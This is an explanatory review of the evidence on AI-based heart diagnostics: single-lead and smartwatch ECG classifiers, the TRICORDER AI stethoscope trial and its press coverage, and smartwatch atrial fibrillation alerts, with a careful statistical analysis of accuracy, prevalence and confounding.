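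### AnyECG-Echo

*Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AnyECG-Echo, a network designed to detect 13 abnormalities of the heart and aorta from a single lead. According to the abstract, the findings prove that wearable ECGs can detect structural disease effectively. But the study used lead I from hospital ECGs, sampled 500 times a second, and didn't test a wearable.

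The study is still valuable as a test of how much information lead I contains. The team trained the network on 37,389 pairs of ECGs and ultrasound reports from a hospital in Beijing, using the same matching approach as the Yale group. They tested it on 4,078 recordings from the same hospital, another 4,523 from a different period, and 16,621 from a hospital in Tianjin. Some results from the first Beijing test group and from Tianjin follow.

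| Condition | AUROC, Beijing | AUROC, Tianjin | Sensitivity, Tianjin | Specificity, Tianjin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement of the whole heart | 0.931 | 0.877 | 65% | 88% |
| Weak pumping | 0.924 | 0.866 | 80% | 78% |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.728 | 0.832 | 81% | 72% |
| Aortic stenosis | 0.835 | 0.714 | 18% | 94% |
| Enlarged left ventricle | 0.868 | 0.698 | 82% | 51% |
| Leaking aortic valve | 0.928 | 0.639 | 34% | 81% |

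The results for weak pumping and an enlarged heart remained reasonably good in Tianjin. For a leaking aortic valve, the network's performance fell from excellent to not much better than guessing. It found fewer than one in five cases of aortic stenosis, although the confidence interval for that AUROC was wide (0.576 to 0.832), which suggests that there were few cases. These losses occurred even though the network was still reading hospital ECGs. Lin's team found that a change of hospital made their networks only slightly less accurate, but for some conditions the drop can be large, and a watch might then lower the accuracy further.

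He and colleagues measure the cost of dropping eleven leads with a "retention ratio", the single-lead AUROC divided by the 12-lead AUROC. In 93% of their comparisons, it was above 90%. This sounds better than it is, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.63, the retention ratio is 90%, but the network has lost 35% of its advantage over guessing:

(0.63 − 0.5) ÷ (0.70 − 0.5) = 0.65

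For weak pumping, the ratio was above 97%, so the loss was small by either measure. This agrees with Cho's earlier result, so it is fairly safe to say that lead I carries most of the information about weak pumping that a network can extract from twelve leads. Testing whether a watch preserves that information requires watch recordings.

### The first tests on real watches

Two studies from 2022 used watches. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Smartwatch ECG for Heart Failure-Reduced Ejection Fraction Detection*, Kwon, Jo and colleagues (2022) tested 755 patients at a Korean hospital, 39 of whom had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Each patient recorded leads I and II, one after the other, on both a Galaxy Watch Active and an Apple Watch 6. One network generated the other ten leads from these two, and a second network used the resulting 12-lead ECG to detect weak pumping.

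The generated leads can't add any information about the patient that the two real leads lack. They put the recording into the form that the second network requires. This network also received the patient's age, sex, height and weight, which probably helped. About three-quarters of the patients with weak pumping were men, compared with about half of the others, so sex alone would have given an AUROC of about 0.63.

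The overall AUROC was 0.934, the same as on hospital ECGs. On the Galaxy Watch, the system found 38 of the 39 cases but raised about 128 false alarms, so its positive predictive value was 22.9%, compared with 22.3% on the Apple Watch. In this hospital, 5.2% of patients had weak pumping. If only 1% of watch wearers had it, the Apple Watch's sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 5%.

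Sensitivity was 97.4% on one watch and 94.9% on the other, but the abstract gives 89.7% for the two combined. A single threshold would have put the combined figure between the other two, so Kwon and colleagues must have used more than one. They may have chosen the thresholds after seeing the results, which makes a test look better than it is. They acknowledge that they made all the recordings in a hospital and that the system might do worse at home.

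Mayo Clinic researchers adapted the clinic's original classifier for weak pumping to a single lead and invited patients to use a phone app to send in ECGs recorded outside the clinic. TechTarget reports that 2,454 patients sent 125,610 Apple Watch ECGs, which shows that patients are willing to make the recordings. El-Medany and colleagues note that only 421 of the patients had a suitable watch ECG within 30 days of an ultrasound scan, and only 16 of those had weak pumping. The AUROC was 0.885, with a confidence interval from 0.823 to 0.946.

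### What sixteen cases can show

A study's total number of participants has almost no bearing on how precisely it measures sensitivity. Only people with the disease count. Suppose a watch finds 14 of 16 cases, a sensitivity of 87.5%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the sensitivity, L, at which finding 14 or more of 16 would happen only 2.5% of the time:

120 × L¹⁴ × (1 − L)² + 16 × L¹⁵ × (1 − L) + L¹⁶ = 0.025

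The 95% confidence interval for the watch's sensitivity runs from about 62% to 98%. The watch might therefore miss one in 50 people with the disease or more than one in three, and the study was too small to show which. If two more of the 16 patients with the disease had fallen below the threshold, the measured sensitivity would have been 75% instead of 88%.

Kwon's 39 cases allow a narrower range, but it is still wide. Finding 37 of 39 on the Apple Watch gives an interval from 83% to 99%. A developer who wants to know the sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, and expects it to be about 85%, needs the following number of cases:

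1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 196

In a group like the Mayo patients, where 3.8% had weak pumping, that would take about 5,200 people with both a watch recording and a scan. At 1% prevalence, it would take nearly 20,000. HOME-ECG's target of 5,000 is therefore about right for hospital outpatients, but it would leave a wide margin of error for healthy watch owners, the largest group of potential users.

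### Recordings that drop out of the results

A watch recording can be too noisy for a classifier to use. Researchers often exclude these recordings, which raises the reported accuracy. Suppose 100 people whose hearts pump weakly each make a recording, 20 of the recordings are unreadable, and the classifier flags 64 of the other 80. The study can report a sensitivity of 80%, even though only 64 of the 100 people got a correct warning.

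An Apple-sponsored study of the watch's rhythm function reported a sensitivity of 98.3% and a specificity of 99.6%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Single-Lead Electrocardiograms* points out that these figures exclude recordings the watch couldn't classify, and that including them lowers sensitivity to 90.5% and specificity to 85.2%. The watch therefore failed to classify about 8% of recordings from people with the rhythm disorder and 14% from people without it.

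Other researchers count unreadable recordings as errors. *Comparative analysis of 6-lead and single-lead consumer-grade electrocardiograms* did so in its main analysis of heart rhythms, where five of 480 single-lead recordings were unreadable. That share was far lower than in Apple's study, so the share of unreadable recordings in one setting is a poor guide to the share in another.

Unreadable recordings probably come more often from people who are old or ill, because they are more likely to have a tremor, dry skin or laboured breathing, which make it harder to hold still and keep good contact for 30 seconds. Excluding these recordings removes some of the patients who most need the test. HOME-ECG excludes poor-quality recordings, so it will show how well the classifier reads good recordings, not how often a person who tries the test gets a correct answer.

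A fair study would report accuracy both with and without the failed recordings, and the number of attempts people needed. Counting every failed first attempt as an error is too harsh if the second one usually works. But someone who gives up after three failed attempts has not been tested, and may later remember being tested and told that nothing was wrong.

Software can improve some poor recordings. El-Medany and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Reljin and colleagues in which a network cleaned up ECGs from an armband. The share of heartbeats whose main spike the software located correctly rose from 61% to 92%. This clearly helps with measuring heart rhythm, but a classifier for weak pumping might not benefit as much, because a program that makes a noisy beat look normal may also smooth away the faint changes the classifier needs. El-Medany and colleagues note that most studies of such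 cleaning measure signal quality rather than the effect on patients.

### When the watch changes

A hospital may keep the same ECG machine for many years, whereas watch manufacturers release new models and software far more often. El-Medany and colleagues warn that a classifier's accuracy can depend on the device's electrodes, sampling rate, filters and built-in software, so Kwon's result on an Apple Watch 6 may not carry over to the Series 7 that the cancer survivors wore.

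An update can change the error rates without causing any visible fault. The hospital network in the table above has an AUROC of 0.88 and a threshold that clears 80% of healthy people. If a new filter lowered everyone's score by 0.3 standard deviations, the AUROC would still be 0.88, but the network would miss 30 of every 100 cases instead of 21. False alarms would also fall, so users might think the product had improved.

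A manufacturer could detect such a change without scanning anyone. In this example, with 2% of users having weak pumping, the share of recordings that set off an alarm would drop from 21% to 14%. A sudden drop after an update would be a good reason to investigate, although it could also mean that healthier people had started using the watch. A better check is to have the same volunteers make recordings with the old and new software on the same day and compare the scores. If the scores agree closely, the earlier validation probably still holds. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs new recordings with ultrasound scans to measure the current accuracy.

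*Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* notes that wearable devices have limited memory and processing capacity. A developer may have to shrink a network to run it on the watch, and the smaller version needs its own test. The alternative is to send the recording to a larger network on a remote computer, but this requires a connection and raises privacy questions.

Testing on several brands at once would show how much a result depends on the watch used. *#ScientificSessions26 Late-Breaking Science announced* (American Heart Association, 2026) lists such a study, WATCH-LV, for 9 November 2026. It covers the detection of weak pumping on watches from different manufacturers and repeated recordings at home. Averaging scores from recordings over several days could reduce the effect of random noise, but it wouldn't correct for a filter that distorts every recording in the same way.

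Developers also depend on companies they don't control. If a manufacturer withdraws a watch or stops supporting it, a working classifier validated on that watch may become unusable, and moving it to another brand means testing it again.

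## The AI stethoscope trial in British general practice

A stethoscope with built-in electrodes avoids some of the problems of a watch, because a clinician makes the recording and can repeat a bad one. The Eko DUO, from the Californian company Eko Health, is about the size of a playing card and replaces the usual chest piece. It has two electrodes and a microphone. A doctor holds it against the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records a single-lead ECG and the sound of the heart. A phone app sends both recordings to a remote computer, where one algorithm checks for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, another for atrial fibrillation and a third for valve disease. Each gives a yes-or-no result.

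The device records sound as well as an ECG. Diseased valves often cause a murmur, an extra heart sound that the microphone can pick up, so the device's results for valve disease are a poor guide to what an ECG alone could detect.

### Accuracy before the trial

Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022), in *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, tested the algorithm for weak pumping on 1,050 adults who came for a heart ultrasound at seven National Health Service (NHS) sites in London. The algorithm was the Mayo Clinic's classifier, retrained on single leads taken from 12-lead ECGs. In this study it used only the ECG, although the device also recorded heart sounds. Staff made one recording at each of four places on the chest and a fifth with the patient's thumbs on the electrodes.

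The algorithm worked best at the upper left edge of the breastbone, over the pulmonary valve, where its AUROC was 0.85. There it flagged 84 of the 99 patients with weak pumping (85%). It also flagged 268 of the 880 without it, so its specificity was 70%. The AUROC was 0.79 when patients put their thumbs on the electrodes, which records lead I, the same lead a watch records.

These figures slightly overstate the accuracy. They leave out unreadable recordings, and six more patients with weak pumping had no usable recording from that position. Counting these patients as missed lowers the sensitivity to 80%, though a doctor in a clinic could repeat the recording. The researchers also set the threshold using the same patients on whom they measured accuracy.

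Combining the chest and thumb recordings in a further statistical model raised sensitivity to 92% and specificity to 80%. But only 37 patients in that test had weak pumping, and the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 78% to 98%. O'Hare's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*, Imperial College London's announcement of the trial described below, gave roughly these higher figures. The trial trained doctors to record from the chest position alone, so the lower figures for that position are more relevant.

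A later American study of 2,960 adults also found an AUROC of 0.85, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*. In *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, Hinze describes a 2026 study of valve disease in 357 people aged 50 or over. Only 13 of them had audible valve disease. The AI stethoscope detected 12 of these cases (92%) and a traditional one detected 6 (46%), but the AI also produced about 30 more false alarms. Trained study coordinators, not general practitioners (GPs), used the AI device, and several of the study's authors were current or former employees of the company that developed it.

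Bachtiger and colleagues studied patients who had already been referred for a heart scan, 10% of whom had weak heart pumping. They therefore called for further studies in general practice.

### The randomised result

TRICORDER tested whether giving GPs the AI stethoscope would lead to more diagnoses. The trial's rationale, given in its protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), was that 70% to 80% of new heart failure diagnoses in Britain come only after an emergency hospital admission, although most of these patients had already seen a GP.

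Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. They randomly assigned 205 practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. Clinicians in the 96 intervention practices received the stethoscopes and training in how to use them, while the other 109 practices continued with usual care. Clinicians had no rules about which patients to examine. Over 12 months, 972 clinicians carried out 12,725 examinations with the device.

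The main outcome was the number of new heart failure diagnoses recorded per 1,000 patient-years. The rate in the stethoscope group was 0.94 times the rate under usual care (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The groups also did not differ in how many patients were diagnosed in the community and how many in hospital. Hinze reports that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not increase significantly either.

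This was an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone in the practices that received the stethoscope with everyone in the practices that did not. A patient whose GP never used the device still counts in the stethoscope group. This keeps the two groups as they were randomly assigned. It also estimates how diagnoses would change if a health service bought these stethoscopes for its GPs.

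The trial was large enough to rule out the 22% increase in heart failure diagnoses that its planners hoped for, since the confidence interval excludes anything much above 2%. However, the outcome included every type of heart failure, because GPs' records rarely distinguish between them, while the algorithm is meant to detect only heart failure with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Bachtiger and colleagues put the share of heart failure patients in that group at about half, so a 4% rise in their diagnoses would appear as a 2% rise overall. Even so, the trial would have shown a large increase in the cases the device is designed to find.

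### Why examined patients had twice as many diagnoses

Most people who heard about TRICORDER heard the result of a second analysis. The researchers compared patients examined with the stethoscope to similar patients from the usual-care practices, and found many more diagnoses among those examined. *Waiting for the details* (2026), a StatsChat blog post by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, quotes the paper's figures for this analysis.

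| New diagnoses | All patients, as randomised | Examined patients against matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) | 2.33 (1.28 to 4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | No significant increase | 3.45 (2.24 to 5.32) |
| Valve disease | No significant increase | 1.92 (1.09 to 3.40) |

The paper's per-protocol analysis compares patients according to whether a clinician used the device on them. This comparison isn't randomised, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Practices were randomly assigned to get the stethoscope, but GPs then chose which patients to examine with it. A GP is much more likely to choose someone with swollen ankles who gets breathless on the stairs than someone with a sore knee.

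A GP who suspects heart failure may order a blood test or a scan whatever the stethoscope's result, so the examined patients would have had more diagnoses than average even without the device. To allow for this, the researchers matched each examined patient with a similar patient from a usual-care practice who had seen a clinician in person at least once. Matching can account for age and past illnesses, which are in medical records, but the records often don't show that a doctor suspected heart failure on seeing the patient.

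An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that in each group 10,000 people visit their GPs, who suspect heart disease in 1,000 of them. Within a year, doctors diagnose heart failure in 3% of the suspected patients and 0.5% of the rest, a total of 75 diagnoses per group. Now suppose the GPs in one group examine their 1,000 suspected patients with a stethoscope that gives random answers, which they ignore. These patients account for 30 of the group's 75 diagnoses.

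The researchers then pick 1,000 controls of the same age and with the same past illnesses from the other group. If GPs had suspected heart disease in 400 of these controls, the controls would have 15 diagnoses, 12 among those 400 and 3 among the other 600. The examined patients would have twice as many diagnoses as their controls, even though the device did nothing and the two full groups had the same number of diagnoses.

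Nobody knows how far this explains the real figures. Florian Klinglmueller, commenting on the StatsChat post, points out that the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease. Matching can correct for recorded differences like these, but they suggest that the groups also differed in unrecorded ways. Lumley adds that the researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to their medical records, so the analysis leaves out the rest. Patients examined with the stethoscope also got their diagnoses sooner, but that finding has the same weakness, since doctors investigate sooner when they are worried.

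The device may still have helped some of these patients, because a positive result could lead a doctor to order a test sooner. Researchers could measure that benefit by randomising individual patients when a GP decides to listen to the heart, so that both groups consist of people a doctor has chosen to examine.

### Can low use explain the result?

The investigators' explanation is that GPs didn't use the stethoscope enough. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, a statement from Imperial, Kelshiker says some practices used it less over time because it added steps and did not work well with their electronic records.

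Many practices lost interest. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds* (2025) reports that after 12 months, 70% of those given the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently. Pillay's commentary on the *Lancet* paper, *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, puts the share that had stopped altogether at nearly 40%. Five practices made 34% of all the recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth. The 972 clinicians averaged about 13 examinations each in a year.

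Pillay also reports that clinicians had to type the results into the patient's record by hand, and that some found it frustrating to get a clean signal. When the researchers asked what would most increase use, clinicians ranked a connection to the electronic record above payment. Under the protocol, each clinician also had to install the app on their own phone and pair it with the practice's stethoscopes. In EAGLE, the American trial described earlier, the classifier analysed ECGs that clinicians had already ordered, so nobody had to make an extra recording.

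However, average use was above the protocol's threshold of five recordings a month per practice, below which the trial's steering committee would consider steps such as more training. The 12,725 examinations come to about 11 a month per practice, or nearly eight without the five busiest practices. The planners had also based their estimate of the trial's size on at least 60 suitable patients a year in each practice, and the average practice examined about twice that number. Many practices did almost no examinations, but even with the total above what was planned, the trial may have needed far more to have a chance of success.

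It is possible to check roughly whether low use reconciles the two results. At most 1.8% of registered patients in the stethoscope group had an examination with the device. The overall effect depends on what share of heart failure diagnoses would have come from these people anyway:

overall rate ratio = 1 + share of expected diagnoses × (rate ratio among those examined − 1)

If the examined patients had only average risk, they would account for 1.8% of diagnoses. Multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would raise the total by about 2.4%, which a trial of this size could easily miss. So far, this supports the investigators.

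But the examined patients were probably at much higher risk than the average registered patient, who was in their mid-forties. Most people that age have no sign of heart disease. If the examined patients had five times the average risk, they would account for 9% of expected diagnoses, and a true ratio of 2.33 would raise the total by 12%. The trial's confidence interval excludes a rise that large. A ratio of 1.28, the lowest value in the interval for examined patients, would raise the total by about 2.5%, which is much closer to the rises included in the trial's interval.

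The figure of five is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the ratio applied to everyone examined, including patients the researchers could not link to a record. Still, the more the examined patients differed from the average, the harder it is to believe that the stethoscope itself doubled their diagnoses. Low use can explain why a modest benefit did not show up in the results, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of an effect as large as a doubling of diagnoses among the patients examined.

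The device's limited usefulness may also partly explain its low use. Doctors tend to keep using an awkward tool if it gives them information they need. Some may have given up because of the typing, and others because most of the alarms they followed up were false. The trial can't separate these reasons, since every practice in the stethoscope group got the same product and much the same support. A further trial could give the device to all its practices and connect it to the electronic record in a randomly chosen half.

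*Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* describes a randomised trial in Nigeria in which the AI stethoscope doubled the detection of pregnancy-related heart muscle disease. The trial took place in obstetric care, and ultrasound is scarce in Nigeria, so doctors there had fewer other ways of finding the disease than a British GP has.

### False alarms and missed cases

About two-thirds of the people flagged for heart failure in TRICORDER did not have it when doctors followed up with a blood test or a scan. As Galvin reported in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds*, the researchers acknowledged this could cause unnecessary anxiety and tests. They advised using the device only for patients with suspected heart problems, not in routine checks.

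Prevalence explains why one alarm in three was correct in the trial, compared with about one in four in the 2022 study. If sensitivity and specificity were the same as in 2022, about 15% of the people examined would need to have weak pumping for a third of alarms to be correct. That is plausible among patients with breathlessness or swollen legs. In routine checks, where perhaps 2% have weak pumping, only about one alarm in 19 would be correct.

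After an alarm, patients usually have a cheap blood test first, and the result determines how urgently they need an ultrasound scan. But according to the protocol, only 10% of British patients with suspected heart failure complete all the tests on time. If GPs used the stethoscope on everyone, the extra referrals could delay scans for people who really are ill.

None of the press statements mentions missed cases. In a comment on StatsChat, Klinglmueller writes that the device had a sensitivity of 20% to 40% and a specificity above 90% in the *Lancet* paper's secondary analyses. He could not find how the researchers had established who was actually ill. If he has read the figures correctly, the stethoscope missed 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 15% in the 2022 study.

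A different outcome could explain much of that gap. The 2022 study tested whether the algorithm detected weak pumping that an ultrasound showed on or near the day of the recording. If the trial counted anyone whose records later contained a diagnosis of heart failure, about half of those patients would have had an ejection fraction above 40%. An algorithm that detected 85% of the patients with weak pumping and almost none of the others would have a sensitivity of little more than 40%. A higher threshold could also explain some of the gap, since the specificity Klinglmueller gives is higher than in 2022.

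The fact that two-thirds of alarms were false isn't enough to determine which sensitivity is right, because at 15% prevalence a test with 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity would also give about one correct alarm in three. With the 2022 figures, a negative result would lower a patient's risk from 15% to about 4%. With 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the risk would fall only to about 12%, and the patient would need a blood test almost as much as before.

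A negative result from this algorithm means only that it did not detect weak pumping. A breathless patient may still have heart failure because the heart empties normally but is too stiff to fill properly. A GP who takes a negative result to rule out heart failure could send that patient home without a blood test.

### The press coverage of 2025 and 2026

The researchers first presented their findings in August 2025 at a cardiology congress in Madrid. According to Lumley, the trial had already finished, and they presented the comparison of examined patients with matched controls. The BBC's *AI stethoscope could detect major heart conditions in seconds* reported that the device made detection of heart failure 2.33 times more likely. It mentioned neither the false alarms nor the practices that had stopped using the stethoscope. LBC's *AI-powered stethoscope could pick up three heart conditions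 'within seconds'*, a Press Association story, quoted Kelshiker as saying that "this trial shows" the stethoscopes could change how late people are diagnosed.

Galvin and Digital Health reported the false alarms and the fall in use. Futurism's *Heart Breaker* made the false alarms its main point, though it mistook the published protocol for the results. Galvin, Digital Health, the BBC and LBC all omitted the randomised comparison. A reader told that the study involved 205 practices and that examined patients had twice as many diagnoses could reasonably conclude that a randomised trial had found that diagnoses doubled.

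Some reports also misdescribed the patients. Galvin wrote that all 1.5 million had symptoms of heart failure, but 1.5 million is the number of patients registered with the practices. Digital Health said the 12,725 examined patients had symptoms and came from more than 200 surgeries, but only 96 practices had the device, and under the protocol a GP could use it on anyone.

The 2026 paper presents the randomised result first. Lumley credits the researchers and *The Lancet* for that, but not for the journal's publicity, which said the stethoscopes "show promise for improving diagnosis". Imperial's statement used the same headline and, in its account of the findings, reported no overall increase. Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* opened by claiming that the device finds disease faster and more often, and attributed the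 overall result to low use. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) also included the overall result, but below a summary that led with faster detection and twice as many diagnoses.

*The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), from the manufacturer Eko Health, describes TRICORDER as one of the largest randomised evaluations of its kind but reports only the increases in diagnoses among examined patients. A GP practice deciding whether to buy the stethoscope would not learn from it that the practices given one diagnosed no more heart failure than the others. According to the company, practices in South London, Sussex and Wales were already expanding their use of the device when this was published.

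## Irregular-rhythm alerts from watches

A smartwatch can monitor its wearer's pulse in the background for months, checking for atrial fibrillation, a rhythm in which the atria quiver instead of contracting in an orderly way. El-Medany and colleagues link this rhythm to 20% to 30% of strokes caused by a blocked artery. Episodes often come and go without symptoms, so an ECG at an ordinary appointment can easily miss them.

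A rhythm alert gives no information about weak pumping or diseased valves, which need the separate classifiers described in the section on smartwatches.

### Two tests on one wrist

In the first test, a sensor on the back of the watch shines light into the skin and measures how blood flow changes with each heartbeat. Software then checks whether the time between pulses varies irregularly.

Apple's software takes a reading from time to time and alerts the wearer only if at least five out of six one-minute readings within 48 hours are irregular, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*. Fitbit's software checks more continuously, but only while the wearer is still. It analyses five-minute stretches that start two and a half minutes apart, and alerts the wearer only after 11 irregular ones in a row. An episode must therefore last at least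 30 minutes (5 + 10 × 2.5) to be detected.

The second test is a single-lead ECG, which newer watches record only when the wearer touches the dial. The software labels it as atrial fibrillation, normal rhythm ("sinus rhythm") or inconclusive. A doctor can later check the tracing for signs of atrial fibrillation, such as missing P waves. The light sensor does not record P waves, so an irregular pulse it detects may turn out to be harmless extra beats.

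The ECG is the better test of the heart's rhythm at that moment, but it can't detect an episode that ended an hour earlier. The light sensor is much more likely to catch a brief episode because it runs for most of the day or night.

### How accurate is the watch ECG?

*Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 studies comparing watch ECGs with 12-lead ECGs. The watches' own software had 86% sensitivity and 94% specificity. When doctors read the watch tracings, sensitivity rose to 96% and specificity was 95%.

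The paper also gives a positive predictive value of 93% for the software. That figure is correct only if about half of the people tested have atrial fibrillation, and far fewer watch owners have it. The table applies the pooled sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people in each of two age groups. It assumes that 0.1% of the younger group and 3% of the older group are in atrial fibrillation when they record the ECG.

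| | Under 40 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| People in atrial fibrillation | 10 | 300 |
| Cases found | 9 | 258 |
| Cases missed | 1 | 42 |
| False alarms | 599 | 582 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.4% | 31% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.99% | 99.5% |

Among the younger people, about one alarm in 70 is correct. Among the older ones, it is nearly one in three.

These results could be too optimistic, because the studies differed greatly. In studies from 2023 onwards, the software had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 78%, compared with 88% and 96% in earlier ones. The paper's discussion states the opposite, that newer studies found higher accuracy. The later studies may have included more difficult patients or treated unclear recordings differently, since the watches themselves have probably not become worse. With the later figures, only about one alarm in ten would be correct in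 the older group.

Most of the 18 studies also tested people with known heart disease or people having a medical examination. Iqhrammullah and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to young people without symptoms.

An ECG is more informative after an alert from the light sensor. If a third of the people who record one straight after an alert are still in atrial fibrillation, about 88% of positive ECGs would be correct, based on the pooled figures. A normal ECG would be less conclusive, because the episode could have ended before the recording.

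### Inconclusive recordings

The software couldn't classify about 15% of the recordings in the pooled studies, or 17% when Iqhrammullah and colleagues left out one study with unusual results. For the Apple Watch, it couldn't classify 20%. Doctors found only 3% to 5% of recordings hard or impossible to read, so most of the recordings the software couldn't classify were readable.

Some results are inconclusive because the software doesn't classify the rhythm when the heart beats too slowly or too fast. The paper lists limits of 50 and 150 beats a minute for the Apple Watch, 50 and 120 for Samsung's watch, and 50 and 100 for the Withings ScanWatch. Atrial fibrillation often makes the heart race, so these limits exclude some people who have it. They can't be the only cause, since the Apple Watch had the widest limits and the most inconclusive results. Movement and tense muscles also spoil recordings.

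Counting unclassifiable recordings as errors can greatly lower the measured accuracy, as in the Apple-sponsored study described earlier. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* describes a study of patients awaiting an electric shock to restore a normal rhythm. When patients could repeat an inconclusive recording, the Apple Watch had a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 100%. When the researchers counted unclassifiable recordings as errors, the figures fell to 66.2% and 73.4%. The software failed to classify 27.9% of first recordings, but doctors could interpret nearly all of them.

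This may help explain why published summaries differ. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Apple Watch Electrocardiogram for Atrial Fibrillation* gives a pooled sensitivity of 94.8% for the Apple Watch, whereas Iqhrammullah and colleagues give 84%.

### The Apple and Fitbit studies

Two large American studies tested the light sensor in ordinary use. Apple funded the first, *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019). Fitbit funded the second, *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022). Both enrolled people who reported no history of atrial fibrillation. The researchers asked participants who received an alert to have a video consultation, then posted them an ECG patch to wear on the chest for up to a week.

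| | Apple | Fitbit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 419,297 | 455,699 |
| Median time monitored | 117 days | 122 days |
| Received an alert | 2,161 (0.52%) | 4,728 (1.0%) |
| Returned a patch with usable data | 450 | 1,057 |
| Atrial fibrillation on the patch | 34% | 32% |
| Later alerts that the patch confirmed at the time | 84% | 98% |

Alerts were much more common in older people. In the Apple study, 0.16% of participants under 40 received one, compared with more than 3% of those over 65, according to MobiHealthNews' *Apple Heart Study results*. In the Fitbit study, 3.6% of participants aged 65 and over received one.

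These rates are far below the false alarm rates for watch ECGs. Eversdijk, Habibović and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection*, cite a warning that screening 10 million people for atrial fibrillation by watch could produce a million false positives. At the Apple study's rate, 10 million people would get about 52,000 alerts in four months, correct and false alerts combined. Requiring repeated irregular readings keeps the number down but misses shorter episodes.

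The 84% and 98% in the last row apply only to people who had already had one alert and then had another while wearing the patch. The patch confirmed 72 of 86 such alerts in the Apple study and 221 of 225 in the Fitbit study. About a third of all patch wearers had atrial fibrillation, so an alert was much more likely to be right than in the general public. Lubitz and colleagues acknowledge that a first alert is probably less reliable.

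Many people also dropped out. Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) reports that only 945 of the 2,161 Apple participants with an alert attended the first consultation. The 34% figure comes from about a fifth of those alerted, and the Fitbit result from a similar share. Some of the others may have gone to their own doctors. The researchers also excluded people who turned out to have a previous diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, although their alerts may well have been correct.

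### Why a later patch can miss the problem

Two-thirds of the people who wore a patch had no atrial fibrillation on it, but some of their alerts may still have been correct. Apple participants put on the patch an average of 13 days after the alert, and Fitbit participants typically after nearly 19 days, so the episode that caused an alert could have ended before the patch was on.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If short episodes occur at random, on average once every d days, the chance that a seven-day patch records at least one is:

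chance of detection = 1 − e^(−7/d)

For someone who has one episode every 18 days, the chance that the patch records one is 32%. We would therefore expect the Fitbit result if every alert had been correct and everyone had episodes about that often, but also if two-thirds of the alerts were false and the remaining people had episodes nearly every day. The patch results alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

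The patch could also find atrial fibrillation unrelated to the alert. Such cases can explain only a small part of the 32%, because earlier studies that gave patches to people without an alert found atrial fibrillation in at most about 5%. The alerts therefore identified a group at much higher risk, although nobody knows how many individual alerts were correct.

In a Michigan study, *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues (2023) asked participants who reported an irregular-rhythm alarm to send in six Apple Watch ECGs. Those with an abnormal or unclear ECG then wore a monitor for a week. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in five of the 76 people assessed, and medical records showed only one more case over the next three years. Most of the alarms were therefore probably false, but the study provides little evidence about watch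 alerts because at least 71 of the 86 people with an alarm had received it from a home blood pressure monitor alone, and only four definitely had one from a watch.

### What people do after an alert

In the Apple study, 57% of the 1,376 alerted participants who returned a survey had contacted a doctor outside the study, and 76% had contacted either an outside doctor or one of the study's own. Of the 787 people who went to outside doctors, 28% started a new medicine and 36% had further tests, according to preliminary results reported by MedTech Dive. Some of this care was probably useful, but the figures don't show how much followed a correct alert.

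The Mayo Clinic looked at what happened in its own clinics and emergency departments. Wyatt, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical evaluation and diagnostic yield following evaluation of abnormal pulse*, searched four months of medical notes for the words "Apple Watch" and found 264 patients who had come in about an abnormal pulse reading. Their tests included:

- a 12-lead ECG for 158 patients
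- a portable heart monitor worn for a day or longer for 103
- a chest X-ray for 64
- a heart ultrasound for 60
- a chest CT scan for 19

Thirty patients (11.4%) received a new diagnosis of a rhythm disorder that doctors could act on, and 13 of those had atrial fibrillation. The notes explicitly mentioned an automatic alert for 41 patients. Six of them (15%) received such a diagnosis, including one of the 15 who had no symptoms.

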